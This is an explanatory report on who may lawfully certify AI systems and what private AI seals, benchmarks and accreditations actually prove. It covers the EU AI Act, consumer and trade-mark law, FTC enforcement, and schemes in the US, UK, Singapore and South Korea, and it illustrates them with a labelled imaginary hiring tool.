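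Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that wanted ratings paid the agencies that issued them. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes damage. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears itself, and it is weaker for harms that never lead to a claim. For example, a job applicant whom an agent unfairly rejects will probably never learn that the agent was insured.

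UL Solutions combines several of these roles too, although an old testing firm has more reputation to lose than a startup. It calls UL 3115 an "Outline of Investigation", a set of criteria it develops itself for new technologies that have no UL Standard yet. A buyer who sees the familiar mark may assume that it is based on an established standard. UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates in March 2026, for an energy management system from Qcells and a smart-building platform from Omniconn.

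UL Solutions assesses robustness, data handling, transparency and human oversight, among other things, and intends UL 3115 to complement existing product safety standards. An AI certificate for an energy management system therefore does not show that the connected batteries are safe from fire, nor would an electrical safety mark on the same cabinet show anything about the AI.

CertifAIEd's criteria vary by product. According to IEEE, the assessors first agree on the scope with the company, then identify the product's ethical risks and choose the relevant criteria before evaluating the evidence. Varying the criteria is sensible because a hiring tool and a music recommender raise different problems, but it means that two products with the same mark may have met different requirements. IEEE also acknowledges that "soft or socio-technical attributes" are difficult to demonstrate.

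IEEE also offers two levels of recognition. An IEEE-licensed assessor can let a company use a logo reading "Assessed with CertifAIEd AI Ethics", and the company can later upgrade to full certification for an additional fee. Few recruiters are likely to know the difference between "assessed" and "certified".

### Scores are not certificates

Researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI in 2024. It translates requirements of the AI Act into benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests, and gives language models a score for each. These scores don't establish that a model complies with the Act, although people sometimes describe COMPL-AI as a compliance check. Nobody has decided, for example, that a robustness score of 0.8 is enough to pass, and nobody reviews the result for a particular use or has to withdraw it when the developer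 changes the model.

Benchmarks have an advantage over certificates because the developer need not agree to them or pay for them. The COMPL-AI researchers tested 12 well-known models and published weaknesses in areas such as robustness and fairness. A certifier whose customers can go elsewhere has less freedom to publish such findings, and companies that fail to earn a private certificate seldom disclose it. A buyer comparing several models may learn more from a public benchmark than from the certificates of the companies that chose to apply.

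### GDPR certification: voluntary but regulated

A voluntary certificate can have a basis in law. Under Articles 42 and 43 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, organisations can choose to have their processing of personal data certified. The certification criteria must be approved by a national data protection authority or, for an EU-wide seal, by the European Data Protection Board, which brings those authorities together. The Board approved the first such seal, Europrivacy, in 2022.

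The certifier needs accreditation from the data protection authority, the national accreditation body, or both. A national accreditation body must apply ISO/IEC 17065 and the authority's additional requirements. Certificates last at most three years. The certifier must give the authority its reasons for granting or withdrawing a certificate, and the authority can also order a withdrawal. A certifier that breaks its obligations risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The university that issued the "safe AI" seal faces no comparable supervision under the AI Act.

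The certificate has some legal effect. An organisation can use it to help show that it complies with the GDPR, and authorities must take it into account when they decide on a fine. But the organisation remains fully responsible, and authorities can still investigate it.

GDPR certification is also limited to processing by organisations that decide how to use personal data, or that handle it for those that do. An employer could seek certification for the way it processes applications with the hiring tool. The tool's maker could too if it hosts the applicants' data, but not if it only sells the software and never handles the data. The certificate would cover data protection, not whether the tool picks good candidates.

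### What the certificates are useful for

Private certificates are most useful in procurement. A large employer with offers from twenty vendors cannot audit them all, so it can reasonably ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to see which have at least organised their work. Registries make this easier. In June 2026 the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies in its public registry could add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries. The risk is that purchasing departments accept a certificate without reading its scope.

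Insurers have little claims history for AI agents, so they can base prices on the tests, which record thousands of attempts to make an agent fail. But an insurer can cover a fairly unreliable agent if the premium is high enough, and the policy may exclude the worst cases. Insurance therefore does not show that an agent rarely fails.

A provider can also put the results in its technical documentation under the AI Act. For the hiring-tool company, a dated report on a statistical test of its software would be good evidence that the tool is accurate. The accompanying certificate would add little, because an authority will want to see the data, the method and the failures.

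Buyers most often overlook the difference between the product the assessors saw and the one the buyers will use. AIUC made this point itself in July 2026 comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. It argued that a provider's certificates do not show that a bank has configured a particular AI system properly, and that certificates should never replace the bank's own judgement. It also disclosed that it profits from outside assessments.

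The argument also applies to AIUC-1. If a bank connects a certified voice agent to its payment system, it has created a system that nobody tested. The same is true of an employer that adds its own instructions to a certified hiring tool, for example to prefer applicants who live nearby. Before signing, the employer should compare the version, settings and uses in the assessor's report with its own plans, and test whatever differs. The contract should also require the vendor to report any major change or loss of the certificate, because otherwise the employer may keep relying on a certificate that has ended.

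## What may a university or company lawfully claim in an AI certificate?

The university can test the hiring tool and publish its findings without anyone's permission, as can consultancies, newspapers and the tool's competitors. The AI Act does not reserve the word "certified" for anyone. Its definition of a conformity assessment body, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, covers any body that does third-party testing, certification or inspection. A firm that does this work can therefore truthfully call itself a "conformity assessment body" without any official status, although many customers will confuse the term with "notified body".

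Legal trouble usually starts when the issuer, or the vendor that paid for the certificate, claims more than the assessment showed. They may imply, for example, that an authority approved the AI system or that a few weeks of testing proved it safe.

Even a truthful certificate can change a product's legal position. If a chatbot company advertises that a university found its chatbot suitable for shortlisting job applicants, the advertisement may make the chatbot a high-risk system.

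### The CE marking and the word "certificate"

The strictest rules protect the CE marking. Under Article 30 of Regulation 765/2008 (European Union, 2021, consolidated text), it is the only marking that attests conformity with the EU laws requiring it. The article bans signs on products that are likely to mislead people about what the CE marking means or looks like. Other marks are allowed if they leave the CE marking visible, legible and clear in meaning. Member states must set penalties for misuse, which can include criminal sanctions in serious cases.

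The hiring tool's login page may therefore carry a seal that reads "Tested by the university, November 2026", but not one with the letters "CE" in rounded type similar to the official marking. An "AI Act conformity mark" is also very risky, because it is presented as serving the same purpose as the CE marking.

Article 48 of the AI Act applies these principles to AI systems and adds a rule on advertising. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, any promotional material that mentions the CE marking requirements must also give that body's identification number. A company that advertises its CE-marked face-identification software without one has either assessed the software itself or broken this rule.

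A provider cannot add the CE marking to an ordinary chatbot to make it look trustworthy. Putting it on the hiring tool now would also be hard to defend, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

Certifiers have misused the CE marking before. During the COVID-19 pandemic, authorities found "voluntary certificates" for protective equipment and other regulated products. Many bore the CE marking, and some bore the number of a notified body that was not notified for the product. The European Commission's *Voluntary certification for products subject of EU technical harmonisation legislation* (2022), a note to national authorities, explained that the issuers had usually checked only paperwork. It asked authorities to consider withdrawing the notification of any body that misused its notification. A notified body that does work outside its notification must label that work "non-notified".

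The officials also took a stricter view of the word "certificate". They wrote that if a company hires an outside assessor when the law does not require one, the result may be called a certificate only if the assessor is a notified body for that specific area. No firm can become a notified body for hiring tools, so on this view no outside assessor could issue a "certificate" that such a tool complies with the AI Act.

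This probably overstates the law. The note is not binding, and the officials cited no provision that reserves the word. But an issuer can easily avoid the argument by calling any document about legal compliance an "assessment report".

### Advertising to consumers

General advertising law covers most other claims, and the AI Act does not change EU consumer law. The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) prohibits businesses from making misleading claims to consumers about, among other things, the results of tests on a product. A claim can mislead through its overall presentation even if every word is accurate. A court or authority can require the business to produce evidence for its claims.

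An annex to the directive lists practices that are always unfair, so an authority need not show that they would influence an average consumer. Three of them matter for certificates:

- displaying a trust mark or quality mark without the necessary authorisation
- claiming that a public or private body has approved a product when it has not, or without keeping to the terms of the approval
- presenting something the law requires of every product in a category as a special feature of one's own offer

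The second practice covers a vendor that keeps the university's seal on a consumer app after the seal has expired. Lawmakers added the third with effect from 27 September 2026, and it can include true statements. For example, once every comparable AI toy has to comply with the AI Act, a toymaker may not advertise compliance as a reason to prefer its own toy.

New rules on "sustainability labels" started on the same day. The European Union (2026) defines such a label as a voluntary mark that promotes a product, process or business by its environmental or social characteristics. The preamble to its amending directive gives working conditions as an example of social characteristics, and also mentions equal treatment and ethical commitments. A "bias-free AI" seal on a consumer loan app could well qualify as a sustainability label.

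A seal covered by the amending directive must come from a public authority or rest on a certification scheme that meets set conditions. One condition is that whoever monitors compliance must be independent of both the vendor and the scheme's owner. A university that writes the criteria, tests the app and awards the seal itself would fail this condition, however good its tests are. A seal about accuracy or cybersecurity probably falls outside the directive, but the boundary is uncertain, and the European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) on the directive offers only preliminary views.

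A university's public mission does not necessarily exempt it from the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. In *BKK Mobil Oil* (C-59/12), the EU's Court of Justice held in 2013 that the directive applied to a German public health insurance fund that had misled its members. On the same reasoning, a university that sells seals for consumer products could be treated as a trader. A university that only publishes research is much less likely to be treated as one.

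Advertisers also have to explain what a seal means. In a 2016 case about a retailer's "LGA tested" seals (I ZR 26/15), Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the retailer should have told consumers where to find the tester's criteria, because consumers have a substantial interest in knowing them. A seal with a link to the test report is therefore legally safer and more useful than a seal alone.

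### Advertising to business buyers

The hiring tool's customers are employers, so the consumer rules do not protect them directly, but Directive 2006/114 on misleading advertising does. It prohibits advertising that is likely to deceive the businesses it reaches and so affect their decisions or harm a competitor. It also covers claims about tests, and a court can demand evidence for them. The directive has no list of practices that are always unlawful, so a court must decide whether the particular claim was likely to deceive its audience. The court might expect a large employer's purchasing department to know more about certificates than a parent buying a toy.

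Member states can give businesses stronger protection, and competitors can sue over a false claim. But competitors may hold equally vague seals and so be reluctant to do so. Private AI certificates mostly serve business buyers, whom the law protects least.

### Owning a certification mark

A university that wants to stop vendors from misusing its seal can register it as a certification mark, a trade mark that distinguishes goods or services the owner has certified from those it has not. Registration gives the owner rights against misuse, but no official standing to certify. The trade mark office reviews the scheme's rules but does not test any AI.

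Under Article 83 of the EU Trade Mark Regulation (2017/1001), the owner of an EU certification mark may not run a business that supplies goods or services of the kind certified. A hiring-software vendor therefore cannot own a certification mark for hiring software, and neither can a university that sells such software. The case is harder if a spin-off sells the software and the university only holds shares in it, because the spin-off is a separate company.

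The owner must also file rules that state which characteristics it certifies, how it tests them, how it supervises use of the mark and what happens to those who misuse it. The owner can lose the registration if it starts supplying such products itself or does not take reasonable steps against misuse.

US law has a similar rule. Under the Lanham Act, the federal trade mark statute, the owner of a certification mark can lose its registration if it produces or markets the goods or services that carry the mark, fails to control the mark, lets others use it for anything except certification, or refuses to certify a product that meets the standard. The last ground would matter if a university turned away competitors of its spin-off.

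These rules bar an owner from supplying the kind of product or service it certifies, but not from advising the companies it certifies or selling them insurance. AIUC, which certifies AI agents and offers insurance for them, could therefore own a certification mark for agents as long as it did not also supply them. A registered mark is poor evidence that its owner is impartial, though it does show that the owner has filed its rules, which buyers can read.

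Many issuers register an ordinary trade mark instead, which can be a mistake in the EU. In *Gözze* (C-689/15), a 2017 case about a cotton-flower symbol on textiles, the Court of Justice held that using an ordinary mark only as a quality label was not genuine use, because such a mark has to show that the products come from a single company responsible for their quality. A university does not make the software that carries its seal, so others could have its registration revoked after five years without genuine use.

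### What the FTC has punished

The clearest cases against issuers come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. The ban also applies to certificates for AI systems, although none of the three best-known cases involved one.

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and told the public that it rechecked every holder each year. In its 2014 complaint, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped these checks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008 but did not make its customers stop describing it as a non-profit. It settled for $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent its checks or corporate status.

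According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, TRUSTe replied that the missed checks were less than 10% of the total. Consumer groups thought the payment was far too low to deter anyone. According to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*, the FTC answered that the payment reflected a significant portion of what TRUSTe had earned from the checks it never did. The groups had a point, since the payment came to less than $200 for each missed check. The order itself was probably the greater threat, because each later violation could cost TRUSTe up to $16,000.

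TRUSTe may have assessed a website properly at the start, but its promise to reassess the site became false when it failed to do so. An AI certification scheme that advertises quarterly tests makes the same kind of promise, and has to keep it for every certificate holder.

The FTC's complaint *In the Matter of Nonprofit Management LLC* (2011) alleges that the company sold "Tested Green" environmental certificates without checking anything. A "Rapid" certificate cost $189.95 a year and a "Pro" certificate $549.95, and the company advertised them in repeated emails to about 30,000 people. The Pro version was supposed to require documents and possibly a site visit, but customers only had to give a name and address and pay by credit card. All 129 who paid received a certificate. The company claimed to have issued more than 45,000 certifications, later 65,000, and to have endorsements from two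 associations, which its owner also owned. According to the FTC's summary, the final order bars the company and its owner from misrepresenting anything they sell and requires them to disclose their ties to endorsers.

The FTC charged Tested Green with giving its customers the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, although it was the customers who showed the seal to the public. Under that legal theory, a laboratory or any other issuer that supplies an unfounded "safe AI" logo cannot simply blame the vendor that displays it.

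In the third case, accessiBe sold a plug-in that it claimed would make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the usual standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities. The law firm Hunton reports that accessiBe promised to meet 30% of the requirements immediately and to have AI handle the rest within 48 hours. The FTC alleged that the plug-in failed on basics such as menus, headings and tables, and that accessiBe had passed off paid articles as independent reviews. In 2025 the FTC approved a final order that requires accessiBe to pay $1 million and bars it from claiming, without evidence, that its automated products make any website compliant or keep it compliant.

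A software company that promises "automatic AI Act compliance" makes much the same claim, but it is harder to prove because the AI Act requires a judgment about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, while the accessibility guidelines have testable criteria.

The agency has also objected to seals backed by real checks. In 2015 FTC staff warned five providers of environmental seals, and 28 businesses using them, that seals can deceive if their claims are broader than the products' benefits. The staff gave an acceptable example, a "Green approved" seal that listed the attributes it covered, such as "recyclable", provided the list was accurate. Under its environmental guidelines, published on the government site eCFR, the agency judges an advertisement by its net impression. The guidelines do not cover AI, but the same reasoning applies. Almost no test could support a claim as broad as "safe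 AI", but a laboratory can prove that a system was "tested for name-based bias in ranking".

The FTC's powers over companies generally extend only to those run for profit, so a genuine non-profit US university may fall outside them. They would still cover a company the university sets up to sell certificates, and state law may apply to both the university and the company.

### Newer cases about AI

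The FTC has since challenged AI vendors' claims about their own products. In 2024 it alleged that Evolv Technologies, which sold AI security scanners to schools, had exaggerated how well the scanners could detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts, which may be worth more to a buyer than a fine paid to the government.

The FTC filed three cases over deceptive AI marketing between April 2025 and February 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). One was against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector worked well only on academic writing and that its accuracy on general text was 53%, barely better than a coin toss. Certificates often mislead in the same way, when a vendor advertises a figure from one kind of data as if it applied to all kinds.

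US law also protects business customers from such claims. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total over false claims about "Active Listening", an AI marketing service.

The FTC is also now investigating claims about the safety of advanced AI. On 14 October 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and marketing (Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The FTC also planned to send demands to outside AI organisations.

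These are investigations and allegations, and nobody has yet shown that either company broke the law. The FTC does not seem to have made a decision against an issuer of AI safety certificates either. Issuers would still be unwise to treat the lack of precedent as permission, since Tested Green's business would have been just as deceptive if its seal had been about AI.

### Three statements rewritten

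Suppose the hiring tool is called Shortlist and its current version is 4.2. The firms and figures in the examples are imaginary.

A consultancy gives the vendor a badge that reads "EU AI Act certified". No official certificate for hiring tools exists, so the badge suggests a status that nobody can grant. It also seems to cover the whole Act, including duties that have not started yet. If the consultancy helped to write the documentation it then reviewed, its verdict isn't independent either. It could write this instead:

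> Between 2 and 20 November 2026, we reviewed the technical documentation of Shortlist 4.2 against Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026. We found gaps in the information on training data and human oversight, which our report of 25 November describes. We did not test the software. The vendor paid us for this review and for earlier advice on the same documentation. We are not a notified body, and this review does not replace the vendor's own conformity assessment.

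The vendor will probably like this much less than the badge, but an employer can use it to see which gaps to ask about.

A university laboratory's "certified safe" has a different defect. It names no harm, no test and no limit, so a reader may take it to cover every danger in every use. The laboratory may have done excellent work on one question, in which case it should describe that work:

> In October 2026 we tested Shortlist 4.2, with its default settings, on 2,000 pairs of invented English-language CVs for office jobs in Ireland. The CVs in each pair differed only in whether the first name was male or female. Before the test, we set a limit of 2% on pairs in which only one CV made the shortlist. There were 14 such pairs, or 0.7% (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 1.2%). In 11 of them, Shortlist left out the CV with the female name. We did not test for bias by age, disability or ethnic origin,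 or in other languages or jobs. The vendor paid for the test. The result does not apply to later versions.

The reader learns that the tool passed, but also that when the name made a difference, it usually hurt women, which the words "certified safe" would have hidden. An employer can also see that the laboratory chose the 2% threshold itself, and can decide whether it is strict enough. The laboratory should sign the statement in its own name unless the university has authorised it to speak for the whole institution.

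The third statement, "ISO 42001 certified AI", comes from the vendor. It may hold a genuine ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but that certificate covers the company's management system, and the phrase transfers it to the software. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for management-system certifiers, tells them to forbid this. Their customers may not put the certification mark on a product or use it in a way that suggests the product conforms. The vendor could write:

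> Our management system for developing and supporting Shortlist is certified to ISO/IEC 42001:2023. The certificate runs from 3 March 2026 to 2 March 2029 and covers our Dublin office. The certifier, whose name and accreditation appear on the certificate, interviewed staff and examined a sample of our procedures and records. It did not test or certify Shortlist 4.2 or any other version.

A shorter version would do for a brochure, as long as it names the company, the standard and the certifier and does not imply that anyone certified the software. The vendor can put the details behind a link, but the last sentence should appear in the brochure itself because it corrects the mistake a buyer is most likely to make.

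### What a buyer should check, and in what order

An employer who is offered a certificate for Shortlist can search the public registers first, since that is quick, and leave the technical comparison until last.

1. Look up the issuer in NANDO, the Commission's database of notified bodies. For an official certificate, the issuer needs a notification under the AI Act that covers the type of system and predates the certificate. No issuer can have one for hiring tools, so the employer already knows that it is looking at a private label.
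2. Look up the issuer in the national accreditation body's register and read the scope. It should name the scheme on the certificate, and the accreditation should have been in force on the day the firm issued the certificate.
3. If the vendor claims a presumption of conformity, look for the standard in the Official Journal. The number and year must match, and the citation may contain restrictions. So far the only match for the AI Act appears to be EN 18286:2026.
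4. Compare the certificate and the report behind it with the product on offer, including its name, version, settings, language and use. Then ask the issuer directly whether the certificate is still valid.

The employer should insist on the report because registers can contain unearned certificates. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an anonymous whistleblower's claim that Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, fabricated evidence for security certifications and sent customers to auditors who approved it without proper checks. The allegations are unproven, but a buyer who had looked only at the certificates could not have told whether the evidence was real. A real report should contain details that are tedious to invent, such as failed tests, dates and the version number.

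## Who may certify AI systems outside the EU?

The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore do not appoint certifiers for AI systems in general, so an employer in Chicago, London or Singapore cannot look up a hiring tool's certifier in a register like NANDO. Some private assessors in these countries have official recognition, but only in particular fields or under voluntary schemes, and that recognition may have no legal effect, as the last column shows.

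| Arrangement | Is it voluntary? | Who recognises the assessor | What a good result changes in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace equipment | No, where a safety rule requires approved equipment | OSHA | The employer may use the equipment |
| US medical devices of some types | Yes, because the maker can go to the FDA instead | FDA | Nothing until the FDA clears the device |
| UK AI assurance | Yes | UKAS, for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers | Nothing |
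| Singapore's AI testers | Yes | AI Verify Foundation | Nothing |
| South Korean AI certification | Yes | The AI Basic Act names nobody | Public buyers give the product priority |

### Laboratories and device reviewers in the United States

No American agency certifies AI in general, though New York City requires audits of hiring tools and some state law requires audits of companies that build the most advanced models. The closest thing to a notified body is a "nationally recognised testing laboratory". The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) often requires employers to use only equipment that such a laboratory has tested or approved, according to OSHA's *Definition and Requirements for a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory (29 CFR 1910.7)*. This duty falls on the employer, whereas EU product law mainly binds the seller.

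To gain recognition, a laboratory must be independent of the manufacturers whose equipment it tests and the employers who use that equipment, according to eCFR's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*. It must also prove it can do the work. OSHA examines its facilities and its procedures for evaluating products, and can later renew, expand or revoke the recognition.

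OSHA recognizes laboratories for particular test standards. Its notice *TUV Rheinland of North America, Inc* records the addition of eleven standards to one laboratory's scope. Another notice, *Curtis-Straus LLC*, explains that recognition gives a laboratory no government authority. A laboratory's approval matters in law only because a safety rule requires employers to look for it.

An AI function is therefore in scope only if one of the laboratory's recognised standards includes a test for it. A mark on a warehouse robot may show that the robot is unlikely to cause a fire or an electric shock, but not that its AI will detect a person in its path. Hiring software is outside the programme because OSHA does not require employers to use approved hiring software. A recognised laboratory can still sell an AI certificate as a private service, but its recognition does not cover that certificate,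 just as the machinery notification of the firm that certified the hiring tool did not cover that tool.

Private reviewers of medical devices in the United States have less power than European notified bodies, which issue certificates themselves. Many moderate-risk devices reach the American market through a "510(k)" submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale. For the types on the FDA's *List of Devices for Third Party Review*, the maker can send the submission to an FDA-recognised reviewer instead. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Releases Final Guidance on 510(k) Third Party Review Program* (2025) explains that only the two lower risk classes qualify and that the scheme frees the FDA's scientists for riskier devices. The FDA still makes the final decision, according to the unofficial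 *FDA 510(k) Glossary*.

Using AI does not automatically disqualify a device from private review. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them through 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. But devices with complex software are generally ineligible for private review, according to the glossary, which probably excludes many AI products. A company that makes software for marking suspected tumours, for example, would have to check whether its exact device type is on the FDA's list.

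### Britain starts with the profession

Anyone in Britain can sell an audit of an AI system. BSI (2025) mentions fears of a "wild west" of unchecked providers, though BSI is an established certifier and benefits when buyers worry about its rivals. In response, the British government's technology department, DSIT, set out its plans on 3 September 2025 in the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. "Assurance" covers testing, auditing and other ways of checking whether an AI system deserves trust.

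The government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance, according to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025). The blogger wildandempty, in *Auditing AI Without Illusions*, describes them as credentials for people, certification of assurance methods, and accreditation of firms. The government chose to start with credentials for people. In *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance*, BCS, the professional body for IT, welcomes plans for an assurance profession with a code of ethics.

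This order makes sense because an accreditation body needs written requirements to judge a firm against, and for many kinds of AI testing nobody has agreed on any. But examiners have much the same problem. If experts disagree about how to test a chatbot for dangerous advice, examiners will struggle to decide who has passed an exam on it. A code of ethics is easier to agree on, but it doesn't prevent an honest auditor from using a bad test.

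techUK's *One year on* (2026) lists the four immediate actions in the roadmap: a consortium to build the profession, a skills framework, a study of what information assessors should get from the companies they assess, and an innovation fund. The consortium now exists, with BCS in the chair. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* describes how its members have divided the work. BCS leads on the profession, while the National Physical Laboratory and the government's AI Security Institute work on measurement. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, leads an industry advisory group. BCS already certifies IT professionals and techUK's members will buy or sell the audits, so neither is a neutral party. The roadmap also leaves product regulation alone, as wildandempty points out, so a future "registered AI auditor" would not have a notified body's powers.

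Accreditation has already begun for some kinds of AI assessment. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, developed accreditation for firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, and BSI announced in November 2025 that it was the first to receive it. In August 2026, the security-testing body CREST began accrediting firms that test the security of generative AI (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). Both schemes cover tasks for which auditors or security testers already had established methods. Accreditation for testing whether hiring tools are fair will probably take longer.

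### Singapore accredits testers

Singapore began with self-assessment. In 2022 it launched AI Verify, a framework and software toolkit that companies can use to test their own AI. The government said in MDDI's *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* that AI Verify did not set ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system was safe. The current version, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, contains 106 process checks under 11 principles. Some checks require only a document. For example, a company can support a claim of transparency with an internal policy on what it tells consumers. An outside auditor can use the same checks, but a company that completes them alone has a first-party report, not a certificate.

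On 14 October 2026 Singapore added a scheme to accredit AI testers. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), accredited five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). Applicants must offer technical testing of generative AI applications as a service. According to the Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, it compares the tests applicants claim to offer with guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for applications built on language models. It also checks their finances, track record and capacity, and expects them to commit to doing business in Singapore.

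Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said that accreditation recognises specific testing skills and does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). The programme is voluntary, and passing a test by an accredited firm gives an AI system no legal status. The Foundation warns that the test does not cover later changes or a customer's own connections to other software.

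Singapore's ordinary accreditation body, the Singapore Accreditation Council, runs a separate programme. In February 2025 it began accepting applications from firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, according to its *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025). Two firms in Singapore could therefore both truthfully advertise that they are "accredited for AI", although one audits management systems and the other tests chatbots by trying to make them fail.

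The Foundation also offers to introduce its accredited firms to customers. This is useful in a young market, but an accreditor that promotes its firms may be reluctant to admit that one of them is bad. Annual renewal reduces this problem a little, because a weak firm must reapply.

### Certificates under South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea, unlike Singapore, has a general AI law. The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Its main duties concern "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used for judgements about employment, according to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The maker of the hiring tool would need plans for managing risks, explaining results and protecting users. It would also have to assign people to oversee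 the tool and keep records of these measures.

In South Korea, the maker of an AI system decides whether it is high-impact and can ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm that decision. The confirmation determines which rules apply, but does not certify that the system complies with them.

Certification is voluntary under Korea's AI Framework Act. Article 30 allows the minister to support private organisations that verify and certify AI on their own initiative, according to Chambers and Partners' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*. Under the same article, providers of high-impact AI are to try to get certified beforehand, and public bodies are to give certified products priority. A certificate can therefore help a company win a government contract, but it does not release it from its other duties. In 2025 the software lobby BSA, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the government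 not to make outside certification compulsory, according to *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (Park, 2026).

One such certificate is Certification of AI Trustworthiness (CAT), from the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA). Yun (2026) calls it a private, self-regulatory scheme and reports that a language model from the telecoms company KT received it in July 2026. TTA has also awarded CAT to the Gyeonggi provincial government for how it governs its use of AI, judged against the international standard ISO/IEC 38507 (Digital Today). A buyer who sees the CAT mark therefore has to check whether TTA examined an AI model or an organisation.

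According to Park, the ministry also asked TTA to draft the guidelines on transparency and on the duties of high-impact AI providers. A CAT certificate may be good evidence of compliance, but the ministry enforces the Act and can reach a different conclusion. Companies could easily mistake the certificate for proof because TTA helped to write the rules. Article 30 does not create an equivalent of the EU's notified bodies, and the Act does not say who should accredit TTA or its competitors.

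Even a certificate that followed the Act closely might show little about how job applicants are treated. Park criticises the Act for mostly protecting the users of AI instead of the people AI affects, and the user of a hiring tool is normally the employer. The main protection for applicants is an assessment of the tool's impact on fundamental rights, which providers only have to "endeavor" to carry out. The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry has suspended most investigations and fines for the first year.

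### What crosses borders

National accreditation bodies review one another's work and agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. Two associations, IAF for certifiers and ILAC for laboratories, set up the international arrangements. If the Singaporean and British bodies have both passed the review for a particular kind of certifier, a British buyer can trust a certificate from a firm accredited in Singapore about as much as one from a firm accredited in Britain.

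These arrangements concern the certifier's competence, so they do not require regulators to accept its certificates. They also do not automatically cover schemes outside the national accreditation system, such as the AI Verify Foundation's. BSI holds both British and Dutch accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, which suggests that it sees some value in a local credential.

Mutual recognition agreements between governments can have more legal effect. Under a typical agreement, each government accepts assessments by approved bodies in the other country, but those bodies apply the importing country's rules. A Korean assessor would therefore test a product exported to the EU against EU law. The AI Act allows such agreements, as explained in the section on notified bodies.

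Otherwise, a certifier needs a separate appointment in each jurisdiction. BSI is an EU notified body, a UK approved body and a registered certification body in Japan (BSI, 2026). It also audits under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which regulators from several countries use the same audit of a manufacturer. OSHA has recognised test sites of the laboratory company SGS in South Korea, Taiwan, Germany, Belgium and Japan, according to PolicyRisk's *OSHA boosts SGS lab's product testing empire*. A laboratory abroad still needs its authority from the country whose law requires the test.

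Governments also publish tables that match one framework to another. Singapore has published one for AI Verify and the AI risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, according to the AI Verify Foundation. The tables save companies duplicate paperwork, but completing one framework does not count as completing the other. A shared test method would help more, and Singapore has proposed one for generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, to make results easier to reproduce and compare (Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*).

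World trade law limits how far countries can use assessments to keep out foreign products. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade prohibits discriminatory assessments and unnecessary obstacles to trade. But the South Korean trade official 고 (2026) argues in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* that the agreement assumes physical goods that stay the same, and that AI raises fundamental questions about how to apply it.

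### An American clearance in a European file

Suppose an American company has FDA clearance for software that marks suspected tumours on scans. It wants to start selling the software in Germany once the AI Act's rules for medical devices apply, in August 2028 under current law. In the company's main study, the software found 940 of 1,000 confirmed tumours.

The company can include the study in its EU technical documentation, and a notified body may well accept it as evidence of accuracy. The FDA clearance is less useful because it was based on the software's substantial equivalence to a device already on the American market. The notified body must decide whether the software meets EU device law and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

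The notified body would check, for example, whether the training scans represented the patients and scanners in German hospitals, and whether doctors could easily overrule the software. If all 1,000 tumours came from two hospitals in Texas, the notified body could demand further tests. The company may not have to repeat a good study, but it still needs the notified body's certificate, its own EU declaration of conformity and the CE marking before it can sell the software in Germany.

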